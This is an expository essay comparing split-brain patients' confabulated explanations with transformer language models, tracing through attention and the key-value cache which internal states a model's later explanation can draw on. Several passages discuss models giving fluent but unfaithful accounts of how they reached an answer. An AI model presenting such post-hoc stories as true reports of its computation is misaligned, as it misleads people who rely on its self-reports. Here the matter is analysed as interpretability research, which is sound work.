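# Split-brain patients and transformer language models: where the architectures differ and what that does to the analogy

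## The split-brain experiment, the transformer and the comparison between them

A split-brain patient has had a callosotomy, an operation in which a surgeon cuts all or part of the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres of the brain. It is usually a last resort against severe epilepsy. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux noticed that these patients fluently explained their actions even when information about the causes had never reached the hemisphere that controls speech. Language models, the AI systems that write text, also explain their answers fluently and sometimes falsely, and several authors have compared the two. The strength of the comparison depends largely on whether anything in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, corresponds to the cut.

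### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Much of the wiring between brain and body crosses over. The left hemisphere receives visual information from the right of the point a person is looking at, and the right hemisphere receives it from the left. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, although both can move either upper arm. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. An intact corpus callosum hides these differences because it passes what each hemisphere receives to the other.

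Each half of the visual field projects to the opposite hemisphere, so Gazzaniga could show a picture to one hemisphere only. He projected it to one side of a screen for about 250 milliseconds, too briefly for eye movements to bring it into the other half of the visual field (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020, *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*). He tested his first patient, known as W.J., this way before and after the operation. Gazzaniga recalled in the 2011 *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* that before surgery W.J. easily named whatever appeared on either side. A month after surgery, W.J. could describe nothing on the left, but he could point to what had appeared there. His right hemisphere had received the picture and could guide a hand towards it, but the surgery had disconnected it from the left hemisphere, which controlled speech.

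Gazzaniga and LeDoux later flashed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. According to Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), each hemisphere had four small pictures to choose from. The right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, correctly picked a chicken to go with the claw. The left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, correctly picked a shovel to go with the snow.

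Then the experimenter asked him why he had picked them. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) gives his reply. "Oh, that's simple," he said. The claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

The left hemisphere, which produced those words, had received the picture of the claw and the sight of the left hand pointing at a shovel, but not the snow scene. The right hemisphere had chosen the shovel, so the honest answer to why he chose it was "I don't know". Instead, the patient gave a reason for the chicken that was right, as far as anyone can tell, and a reason for the shovel that was wrong, both with the same assurance. A listener could not have told which was wrong, but Gazzaniga and LeDoux could because they had chosen the pictures themselves.

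Saying that a hemisphere saw or knew something is shorthand. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, use it for convenience but point out that "the left hemisphere" means the whole patient minus the disconnected right hemisphere. The separation is also incomplete. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view, even when they respond in speech.

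### The interpreter

Gazzaniga used the name "interpreter" for the process in the left hemisphere that makes up reasons for a person's actions, whatever their real cause. He remembered first asking "Why did you do that?" about twenty-five years into the work, but that must be a loose count, because he started in 1961 and he and LeDoux published the experiment in 1978.

A false reason like the one the patient gave for the shovel is a confabulation. Unlike a liar, the speaker believes what he says and does not realise that the real cause is unknown to him. The interpreter does not always confabulate, since it also supplied the reason for the chicken, which was true. On Gazzaniga's account, the same process produced both reasons, and its accuracy depends on what information has reached it.

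Other tests followed the same pattern. When the experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere, he stood, and when they asked him why, he immediately gave a reason. Accounts differ on what he said. LeDoux and colleagues report that he said he needed to stretch, which they call "pure confabulation"; Marinsek and Gazzaniga report that he said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. In another test, the right hemisphere received the word "smile" and the left the word "face", and the patient drew a smiling face. When asked about it, he said, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face ..." The left hemisphere had only the word "face" and the finished drawing, and it constructed the rest of the explanation from those.

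Tests with written commands only work if the patient's right hemisphere can read, and Gazzaniga came to think that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. The chicken-claw test needs only pictures, so it is safer to generalise from, though it is famous because of a single patient's reply.

There are at least two accounts of why the left hemisphere does this. In one, based on cognitive dissonance theory, the patient is uncomfortable when he notices his body doing something that "he" did not start, and a story relieves the discomfort. Marinsek and colleagues instead propose, from a review of patients with brain damage, patients with delusions and healthy volunteers, that the left hemisphere tends to form hypotheses and the right tends to reject those that conflict with the evidence. If they are right, a callosotomy deprives the left hemisphere of information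 about what caused the action and also of the right hemisphere's check on its explanation.

The interpreter seems to work even in people who have not had the operation. The psychologist George Wolford had people guess whether a light would appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80 percent of the time, in random order. Always pressing "top" would have been right 80 percent of the time, but people looked for a pattern and scored 68 percent, the score expected from guessing "top" on a random 80 percent of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Rats learn to press "top" every time, and so does the isolated right hemisphere. The left hemisphere looks for a sequence and, when asked, always has a theory about it. Gazzaniga concludes that the interpreter is at work in everyone. Surgery exposes it by removing information it would otherwise have had.

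### How authors apply it to language models

The analogy usually compares a language model that is asked for its reasons to the patient's left hemisphere. On this view, one process produces the answer, and another produces the explanation by making up a plausible account of the first. Writers differ in their grounds for the analogy and in their purposes for using it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the split-brain comparison to warn that people too readily trust chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer, as an account of how the model got there. In an appendix, they describe the interpreter as fabricating a coherent story that masks the brain's parallel workings. They suggest, as "a speculative analogy", that language models may similarly turn parallel computation into sequential stories. They explicitly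 do not claim that models think like humans.

Transformers do compute in parallel. When a model is asked for 24 ÷ 3, it does not carry out a long division, even if its written steps look like one. Several components work on the numbers simultaneously, and one may be recalling a memorised fact while another places the problem in the multiplication table for 8 and a third computes the division. A single line of text can follow at most one of those routes, which is a good reason to expect a model's explanations to be incomplete but only a weak reason to expect a split brain. The patient explained the shovel wrongly because the snow scene never reached his left hemisphere, which would have missed the connection however simple the right hemisphere's route from snow to shovel was. His explanation therefore lacked the whole cause, rather than some of the detail. The timing also differs, because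 chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it, while the patient spoke after his hands had moved. His closer counterpart is a post-hoc explanation, a reason that a model gives once the answer is already there.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also use the experiment as a warning, in their case about natural language autoencoders. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this kind of system in 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one internal vector (a long list of numbers) from one layer of that model and describes it in a few short English fragments. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and training rewards the verbalizer according to how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can score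 well without being true. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to rebuild the vector. If the rest were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording shifted the rebuilt vector.

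They retell the chicken-claw experiment alongside other experiments on self-report. In one, people with intact brains gave reasons for preferring a photograph of a face they had rejected, after the experimenters had secretly swapped the pictures. Of the published uses of the analogy, theirs comes closest to a physical separation, since the verbalizer is a separate network and receives a single vector from a single layer. The parallel is imperfect because the verbalizer receives the state it has to describe, while the patient's left hemisphere never received the snow scene. The verbalizer lacks the rest of the computation, which would show what that state goes on to do.

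In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) uses the interpreter to explain how chain of thought relates to narrative theories of consciousness. These theories hold that conscious experience consists partly of a story that the brain tells about itself, and that this story does not match the brain's underlying processes. Gazzaniga's patients are the main empirical support for that view. Šekrst argues that chain of thought looks like such a story, because a capable model can often solve a problem internally and write a plausible account afterwards, and its developers reward reasons that satisfy human readers. If the narrative theories are right, Šekrst concludes, training a model to report its computation faithfully would remove the feature that those theories associate with consciousness. Šekrst does not claim that models are conscious.

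This argument depends on the interpreter but not on the surgery, because the theories it draws on apply to everyone. The analogy therefore contains two comparisons, and either can hold without the other. A model may resemble the interpreter, in that it produces reasons whether or not it has the real ones. It may also resemble the divided brain, in that something prevents the real reasons from reaching the process that writes the explanation. Fluent false explanations are evidence for the interpreter comparison. The divided-brain comparison is a claim about architecture, so checking it requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

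### One question through a transformer

Given the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", the model first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Here each word would probably be one token and the question mark another, for a total of eleven. A token's position is its place in the text. At each position, the model looks up a vector for the token, typically thousands of numbers long.

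That vector is the start of the position's residual stream. The transformer consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen, and every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to the stream *h* at a given position:

*h* ← *h* + what attention brings in from this and earlier positions

*h* ← *h* + what a feed-forward network computes from *h* alone

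Each position has its own stream, and the feed-forward step operates on each stream separately. Information can pass between positions only through attention.

Attention works by matching. From the stream at each position, a layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position *i* is compared with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and the better the match, the greater the weight on *j*:

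weight on *j* = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all positions up to *i*

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The weights add up to one. The layer averages the values using these weights and, after a further multiplication, adds the result to the stream at *i*. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units that researchers call attention heads. In the example, one head might bring information about "Dallas" to the question mark at the end, and another might bring information about "capital". A feed-forward step, there or back at "Dallas", can add that the state is Texas.

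After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. "Austin" might get 95 percent, with the rest spread over "The", "Texas" and thousands of other tokens. The program that runs the model then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling that happens outside the network. The chosen token is added to the text at the twelfth position, and the model computes a residual stream for it too.

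The model does not need to recompute the first eleven positions, because their keys and values at every layer are still in memory, in the key-value cache, and the new position reads them from there. If the user asks "Why Austin?", the model writes its explanation token by token, using the same layers as before. Each new token can draw on the text so far and, through attention, on cached results of the computation that led to "Austin". The patient's left hemisphere had no comparable access to the processing that led to the choice of the shovel. At first look, then, the transformer has a connection that was cut in the patient, although the cache does not hold everything the model computed.

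Researchers can test whether a model computes "Texas" on its way to "Austin". Jack Lindsey and colleagues did so in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in an experiment that Šekrst and Geld take as their standard of a good check. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a second network built to imitate the original, so their labels are only as good as the imitation. But the changed answer came from the original model, and the researchers probably would not have predicted it if they had been wrong about what the Texas feature represented.

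Researchers use three related techniques to study what a model's internal states contain and do.

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as which state is under discussion, from a model's internal vectors.
- Concept injection means adding a vector that stands for a concept to a model's internal state and watching what changes.
- Activation patching means replacing an internal state with the one from another run, for instance a run on a question about Oakland, to see whether the output depends on it.

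A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Injection and patching test for effects, but Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention may unintentionally shift other meanings, because transformers spread their computation over many parts.

### Four questions about an explanation

When Gazzaniga and LeDoux heard the patient's explanation about the chicken shed, they knew what had caused his choice, which part of the brain that cause had reached and what it had done there. People who read a model's explanation seldom know any of this. They have to establish it by answering four questions.

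1. Was the cause within reach of the explanation? For the shovel it was not, since the snow scene was in the right hemisphere and the words came from the left. For a model, the matter turns on what the positions where it writes the explanation can read, either in the text or in the cache.

2. Was the cause a state of the model at all? The snow scene was at least a state of the patient's brain. Suppose instead that a model gives "Houston" a probability of 2 percent and the random draw happens to land on it. The model's states account for the 2 percent, but nothing inside the network settled the matter in favour of Houston, and no amount of access to those states would turn up a reason why it won.

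3. Did that state influence the answer? The snow scene did, as the shovel shows. In a model, a probe might find "Texas" in the residual stream even if the answer came by some other route, such as a memorised link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". An explanation that mentioned Texas would then be true about geography and wrong about the model.

4. Did the explanation draw on it? A model that writes "because Dallas is in Texas" may be consulting the state that produced "Austin", or it may be working out afresh, from the question and the answer on the page, what a sensible reason would be. The two sentences would look identical. If the state was there, had its effect and lay within reach, and the explanation still made no use of it, the result is a functional disconnection: the route exists, but the process that writes the explanation does not use it. The patient's case was different,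 because for him the route itself was gone.

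## What callosotomy disconnects and what it leaves connected

A callosotomy cuts the main route between the hemispheres, but other routes remain, and patients' everyday behaviour gives little sign that anything is missing. In 1939 a group of patients in Rochester, New York, became the first to have the operation for epilepsy. Researchers examined them at length and found no significant change, a result that many accepted for two decades (Rosen 2018, *One Brain. Two Minds?*). Experimenters detected the operation's effects only when they found a way to give information to one hemisphere at a time. To look for a counterpart in a machine, we need to know which transfers of information the operation stops and which survive it.

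### Keeping a stimulus to one hemisphere

Flashing a picture to one hemisphere works only if the patient keeps looking at a spot in the middle of the screen. In *Visual integration across fixation*, each picture appeared for 0.12 seconds. The experimenter, who could not see the pictures, used an eye tracker to start each trial only when the patient was looking at the spot. The researchers then discarded every trial in which the patient's eyes had moved sideways by more than about 1.3 degrees.

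Testing touch requires less equipment. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) blindfolded their patients, put an object in one hand and used a towel to prevent any sound from revealing what it was.

The patient answers with the left hand, the right hand or speech, and the type of answer determines whether information has to cross between the hemispheres. He can name a picture on the right without information crossing, but to name one on the left he needs information from the right hemisphere. Bekir and colleagues count a patient as disconnected on a task if he beats chance when one hemisphere can do it alone and performs at chance when information has to cross. The first requirement rules out patients who cannot see or feel the stimulus or understand the task.

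### What fails to cross

Three of the patients, NR, TJ and LJ, had a complete callosotomy. The table shows how many answers each got right, first when one hemisphere could do the task alone and then when information had to cross between the hemispheres.

| Task | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying how many fingers the experimenter held up on the right / on the left | 4 of 5 / 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 | no result |
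| Showing where a touch fell, with the same hand / with the other hand | 7 of 8 / 3 of 8 | 26 of 26 / 4 of 30 | 3 of 4 / 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand / in the left hand | 5 of 5 / 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 / 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 / 1 of 5 |

Some of these counts are very small. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand. The researchers put the guessing rate at one in five, but five trials are too few to distinguish his score from chance. TJ's results on the touch test are the strongest evidence. She found the spot every time with the hand that the experimenter had touched, but only 4 times in 30 with the other hand.

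Most patients also cannot compare two things on opposite sides of the spot. They can tell whether two shapes match if both are on the same side, but they guess if there is one on each side. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from rival camps in the field, cites exceptions who can make the comparison.

Combining two words into a new meaning also fails, although it can look as if it succeeds. *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* (Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, 2000) describes a test in which Kingstone and Gazzaniga flashed one word to each side, such as "tooth" and "brush", and asked a patient, J.W., to draw what he had seen. He often drew the combination, but much more often when he could see the paper, so he may have combined the words on the page rather than in his brain. He never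 drew the combined meaning of pairs such as "break" and "fast", where neither word suggests it. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the words were "hot" and "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it.

### What still crosses, and by which routes

According to de Haan and colleagues, every patient tested so far can detect and locate things anywhere in view, responding with either hand or in speech. The researchers suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant only that they could not identify what was there. Patients can also judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots that appear in quick succession, one on each side, look like a single moving dot.

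Some of this information probably travels beneath the cortex, the outer layer of the hemispheres, through structures that the operation leaves intact. The superior colliculi, a pair of structures in the midbrain, combine visual information from both sides and send it to both hemispheres. These routes seem to carry only coarse information. Funnell and colleagues describe a patient who could name a digit that had gone to the right hemisphere, but only when the patient knew it would be one of two particular digits. The same patient could not say whether items on opposite sides matched.

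Other commissures, smaller bundles of fibres that join the two sides, often survive as well. Surgeons cut them all in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others, and sometimes they miss a few fibres of the corpus callosum. Five years after one woman's surgery, a scan showed fibres remaining at both ends of her corpus callosum. Earlier tests had found no transfer of perceptual information between her hemispheres, and she was still at chance when Funnell and colleagues had her compare the colour, size, shape or number of objects on opposite sides. Yet when given pairs of words like "break" and "fast", she drew the combined meaning every time. Evidently some of a word's meaning could cross between her hemispheres even though visual detail could not.

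Some apparent transfers of information between the hemispheres may not be transfers. If the right hemisphere can steer the right arm, a patient can point with the right hand at something that only the right hemisphere received. The joint review treats as unsettled whether one hemisphere can control the arm on its own side without the other's help. Such control cannot explain correct spoken answers.

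After callosotomy, one hemisphere can still inform the other by cross-cueing, which works through outward behaviour such as a movement or a sound. The Association for Psychological Science's *Orchestras Without a Conductor* reports an example from Gazzaniga's keynote address to the association. Experimenters flashed the word "Texas" to J.W.'s right hemisphere, and he could not say what it was. When they asked him to draw it, he drew a cowboy hat. His left hemisphere could see the drawing, and with its help he eventually said "Texas".

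Another patient, D.R., could make hand signs on request with her right hand but struggled with her left. Gazzaniga and his colleagues found that she succeeded with her left hand only by copying her right, and that she could not make the signs with it at all when her eyes were closed. This is better evidence than the hat example, because closing her eyes removed only the cue.

A cue can also be invisible to onlookers. Patient L.B. could name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere, but he took steadily longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues say it was unclear whether tiny muscle movements or a subcortical route carried the signal.

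### The dispute since 2017

In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues tested two patients with complete callosotomies, both at least a decade after surgery. The patients detected stimuli almost perfectly on either side and located them well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. In further tests, one of the patients could not compare pictures across the midline, as the classic account predicts. He was better at naming pictures on the right and at matching pictures on the left, but it made no difference whether he responded with either hand or in speech. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. Their results also imply that information about the left side of the screen had somehow reached speech.

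Volz and Gazzaniga replied that Pinto and colleagues had tracked the patients' eyes while the stimulus was on the screen but not while they answered, so an eye movement could have revealed the location. In their 2018 letter, Volz and colleagues added that these patients had had years to learn cues too small for an observer to see. Pinto and colleagues thought such cross-cueing unlikely because it would carry only about one bit of information, enough to choose between two options, and because responses that required information to cross between the hemispheres were no slower.

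Choosing among eight digits takes three bits, so if L.B. was cross-cueing, one bit is too low a limit. But his method was slow, and even when he and another patient had only two numbers to choose from, their spoken answers took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer if the number had gone to the right hemisphere. Response times for the spoken answers in the 2017 experiments might have helped to show whether those answers depended on cross-cueing, but, as Volz and colleagues point out, Pinto and colleagues did not report them.

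Michael Corballis and colleagues argued in a letter that both sides were paying too much attention to cross-cueing. As Rosen summarises it, they proposed a midbrain route that runs from the superior colliculi through the pulvinar nuclei to the parietal lobes, with a crossing between the two colliculi. Such a route would explain reports of location well, but if subcortical routes carry only coarse information, it would be a weaker explanation for reports of what a picture showed.

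The two camps even disagreed about whether such reports had occurred. Volz and colleagues write that the patient could report the location of a stimulus across the divide but not its identity, while Pinto and colleagues report that identification was well above chance regardless of how the patients answered. The 2020 joint review, whose twelve authors include Volz and Hillyard, supports Pinto and colleagues on this point. It describes perception as largely divided and the control of responses as largely unified, at least under certain conditions. It leaves open how much each route contributes and finds the evidence insufficient to say whether consciousness is divided.

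In 2023, *Visual integration across fixation* reported two experiments on one patient, DDC. In the first, he saw two shapes at once and said whether they were the same. He was at chance when the shapes were on opposite sides of fixation. In the second, he saw a square or a circle, and then either an X or a question mark. He had to answer "X" if he saw an X and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. When the two appeared on opposite sides, he was right 80.8 percent of the time, about as often as when they appeared on the same side. The researchers infer that the surgery had destroyed a fast, automatic route, but that a slower one was available when the task forced him to use it deliberately.

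If the researchers are right, DDC's failure in the first experiment was partly a functional disconnection, meaning that a route existed and he did not use it. But the evidence for that slower route is modest. On the trials that ended with a question mark, he scored 68.7 percent across the divide, and someone who recognised the question mark and then guessed between square and circle would have scored 50. Each answer also required only one bit to cross, which is the most the researchers think cross-cueing can carry. They doubt that he was cueing because they think he would have noticed.

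The newer patients fit the classic account better. Bekir and colleagues found no sign that NR, TJ or LJ could respond equally well whichever hemisphere had received the information. Most of the tasks required more than detection, but TJ could not even transfer the location of a touch from one hand to the other. All three were tested between 6 and 34 months after surgery, so they had had far less opportunity than the 2017 patients to learn to compensate for the cut, which may explain the difference.

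### A patient with one centimetre left

Bekir and colleagues also tested a man they call BT, whose surgeon had left intact about one centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part of the corpus callosum. In textbook anatomy, the splenium carries visual information and a region further forward carries touch, so the researchers expected visual information and little else to pass between BT's hemispheres.

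He showed no disconnection on any task. He counted fingers correctly on both sides (4 of 4 each) and was right 9 times out of 10 about whether the numbers on the two sides matched. He located all ten touches with the opposite hand and named four of five objects in his left hand. NR, TJ and LJ had intact subcortical routes too, so those routes alone do not explain his performance.

BT is only one patient, tested in few trials, and the first tests came almost six years after his operation. Earlier patients who kept only the splenium failed some transfer tests within six months of surgery, so BT's brain may have reorganised around the remaining connections. The part of his callosum left intact may also have been large enough to cross a threshold that theirs did not. On either explanation, the share of fibres a surgeon cuts is a poor guide to what the patient can no longer transfer. Similarly,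 a narrow connection in a machine is not equivalent to a severed one.

### Four conditions for a counterpart

These cases suggest three conditions that a machine must meet for the comparison with a split brain to hold, and a fourth that it may meet.

1. A particular piece of information has no internal route to the speaker, meaning the process that produces the explanation. The condition has to name the information, because a patient may be able to say where a picture was and not what it showed.

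2. The part that holds the information can act on it. With her right hand, TJ could not arrange four coloured blocks into a square, let alone copy a pattern. Her left hand quickly copied five patterns out of six. Information that had simply been lost would have guided neither hand.

3. The speaker does not notice the gap. In DDC's matching experiment, he was highly confident on 52 percent of the trials with shapes on opposite sides, where he was guessing, and on only 21 percent of those with both shapes on one side, where he was not. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could locate touches on it, and she blamed her right hand's trouble with the blocks on her eyesight.

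4. Information may still pass through outward behaviour. J.W. remained a split-brain patient after he had read "Texas" off his own drawing. But an experimenter who wants to show that an internal route exists has to block the outward ones first, as D.R. did by closing her eyes. For a language model, the obvious outward route is the text it has already written.

The third condition has the weakest support. L.B. knew that he was counting, so a patient can be aware of at least the workaround. Fewer than a dozen patients took part in most of the first fifty years of split-brain research, and the interpreter findings, which are the evidence that patients explain away what they have missed, come from only a handful of them. Often the evidence is one remark by one person, as with the chicken shed. TJ's remark about her eyesight is recent and comes from a new group of patients, but it is also an anecdote,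 from a task that the experimenters stopped after two attempts.

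## Which earlier states a later token can read

In a transformer, the attention formula largely determines which earlier internal states an explanation could draw on, so anyone who knows the model's design can work this out without running the model. The explanation could draw on most of the computation behind an answer, except for a small part at the very end.

Each position has its own residual stream, so a model's answer and its explanation come from different streams, although people sometimes say they share one. In the Dallas example, the question takes up positions 1 to 11, and the stream at position 11, the question mark, produces "Austin", which becomes the token at position 12. If the user then types "Why Austin?", the new text fills positions 13 to 15 (real chat programs also insert a few marker tokens), and the stream at position 15 produces the first word of the explanation. Inside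 the network, only attention can carry the results computed at position 11 to position 15.

### What each layer makes available

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out attention with the layers marked, which makes it possible to trace where each part comes from. Let *h*(*l*, *i*) be the residual stream at position *i* as it leaves layer *l*, and let *h*(0, *i*) be the vector that the model looks up for the token. Leaving out some rescaling, an attention head in layer *l* computes:

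*q*ᵢ = *h*(*l* − 1, *i*) *Q*

*k*ⱼ = *h*(*l* − 1, *j*) *K*

*v*ⱼ = *h*(*l* − 1, *j*) *V*

output at *i* = (*w*ᵢ₁ *v*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂ *v*₂ + … + *w*ᵢᵢ *v*ᵢ) *O*

The weights *w*ᵢⱼ come from matching the query with the keys. *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* are matrices (tables of numbers) that the model learned in training and applies at every position. The query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v* all come from *h*(*l* − 1), the vectors that enter the layer, so in layer 1 they reflect only the token and its position in the text, and by the last layer they also reflect everything the earlier layers have added.

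No layer computes a key or a value from the last layer's output, so neither that output nor the probabilities derived from it go into the cache. If a user asks how sure the model was of "Austin", the model cannot look up the 95 percent. It has to estimate the figure from the text and from what it computed before the last layer.

The cache also omits the queries, the attention weights *w*ᵢⱼ and the intermediate numbers inside the feed-forward network. Each layer adds their results to the stream, so a later position can read a state that contains "Texas", but the cache has no separate record of which heads fetched "Dallas" to produce it.

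### To the right and upwards

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) defines its models so that the residual stream at a position after one layer is a function of the previous layer's streams at that position and all earlier positions. Information can therefore move to a later position only by moving up a layer at the same time, and it cannot move to an earlier position or a lower layer.

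Layer 1 can use a later layer's result only after the model has written it into the text. The model produces a token from the last layer's output at position 11, and layer 1 then processes that token at position 12. This resembles cross-cueing in a split-brain patient. J.W., for example, could say "Texas" after he had seen the cowboy hat that his own hand had drawn.

In a hypothetical four-layer model, the fact that Dallas is in Texas first appears at position 11, in the feed-forward step of layer 3. Layers 1, 2 and 3 compute their keys and values at that position before the fact is there. Layer 4 computes its own from *h*(3, 11), which contains the fact, so position 15 can read "Texas" from position 11 only at layer 4.

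| Where the fact first appears at position 11 | Layers at which a later position can read it | Attention steps left after the earliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| In the token's own vector | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Layer 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 4 | None | – |

After position 15 has read "Texas" at layer 4, only one feed-forward step remains before the model scores the vocabulary. That may be enough to make "Texas" the next word, but not to do anything that needs another attention step, such as comparing Texas with a state that the user mentioned. The fact is now in *h*(4, 15), which no later position can read, so position 16 would have to read it from position 11 again. But if the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the fact becomes part of the text and is available to later positions from layer 1 onwards.

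In a four-layer model, a fact that first appeared in layer 4 could change the answer, but no later position could read it. Such a fact would meet two of the conditions for a counterpart to the split brain, because it has no internal route to the explanation and the part of the model that holds it can act on it. Very little information in a real model is this isolated. With 80 layers, later positions can read a fact from layer 40 at any of the next 40 layers, and the only information they can't read at all is what layer 80 adds.

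These limits apply to models that write from left to right. Attention runs both ways in some other models, including many diffusion language models, which fill in text in any order. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out that the keys and values of every token in these models depend on the whole sequence. Adding "Why Austin?" would therefore change the states at the original question.

### Seventeen bits against 163,840 numbers

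A written token carries much less information than the cache. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so choosing one token conveys at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or just under 17.

The same document gives the model 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, divided among 64 attention heads, which makes 128 numbers per head. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of how fast hardware can run language models, also lists 128. To save memory, groups of eight heads share their keys and values, so each layer stores only eight sets of each. For every position, the cache therefore holds

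80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 (keys and values) = 163,840 numbers.

At 16 bits per number, that comes to about 2.6 million bits, some 154,000 times what a token can convey.

This comparison measures storage, so it overstates how much information the cache holds. *Trace as State* (2026) notes that each new state of the cache is a fixed function of the previous state and the new token. Everything stored at position 11 thus follows from the weights and eleven tokens, which together convey at most 187 bits. Given the weights, the cache contains no information that the text lacks. But it does store results already computed, so a position that can read "Texas" directly does not have to spend layers working it out from "Dallas".

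The channel is also narrower at any single layer than the total suggests. For each position, a layer stores values totaling 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers, an eighth of the width of the residual stream. The keys are equally large, but attention uses them only to decide how much weight each position gets. Some of the stream's content must therefore go unread at that layer, although a later layer may pass it on.

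### Losing the cache and losing the text

If the user closes the conversation after "Austin" and comes back a week later to ask why, the program, having deleted the cache, feeds the saved text through the model again. The same weights reading the same tokens compute the same states, including the one at the question mark that produced "Austin". The new words at the end don't change those states, because no position can read later ones. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal prefix invariance. When the model generates its explanation, it can therefore read the same earlier states as it could have a week before. In a post about their experiments on cached states, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues remark that storing the cache or recomputing it makes no difference for the model.

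Running a model with a cache and without one gives the same results only up to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and using a cache changes the order. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) had three small open models solve school mathematics problems both ways. With 16-bit numbers, the two texts diverged in every case, even when the program always chose the highest-scoring token. With 32-bit numbers, the two procedures never chose different tokens.

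The errors were tiny, about 0.036 percent on average. They changed which token was chosen when two were nearly tied, and the texts diverged from there. When a model explains an answer it has already written, the answer's text is fixed, so the errors cannot grow in this way. But if "Austin" had only just beaten "Texas", the recomputed state might favour "Texas", and the explanation would then be based on a state that would have given a different answer.

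Losing part of the text does far more damage. If the program keeps "Austin" but drops the question, the model recomputes the state at "Austin" without the mention of Dallas, and the position that produced the word no longer exists. A different model given the whole transcript also lacks the original states. Its weights compute different ones, so it can explain the answer only from the text.

### Windows, eviction and compression

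A cache that grows with every token takes up a lot of memory, so developers have found several ways to shrink it. Each removes different information that the model could otherwise use when explaining its earlier output.

With a sliding window, a layer lets each position read only a fixed number of recent positions. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, an open model Meta released in August 2026, repeats a block of four layers, three with a window of 2,048 tokens and one without. If the four-layer model above followed this pattern, any later position could read "Texas" from layer 3 at layer 4. Nearby positions could read a fact from layer 1 at layers 2, 3 and 4, but distant positions could read it only at layer 4, when almost no computation remains.

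The original Mistral 7B uses windows at every layer, so information can travel further than one window only in several hops, each of which takes it up a layer. DeLise and Cromelin calculate the maximum reach as *L*(*W* − 1) positions for *L* layers and a window of *W*. A fact that first appears in layer *l* has only *L* − *l* hops left, so it can travel at most (*L* − *l*)(*W* − 1) positions. Results that take more layers to work out therefore have a shorter reach. With four layers and a window of 2,048, the identity of a token could travel 8,188 positions, a fact from layer 1 could travel 6,141, and "Texas" from layer 3 only 2,047.

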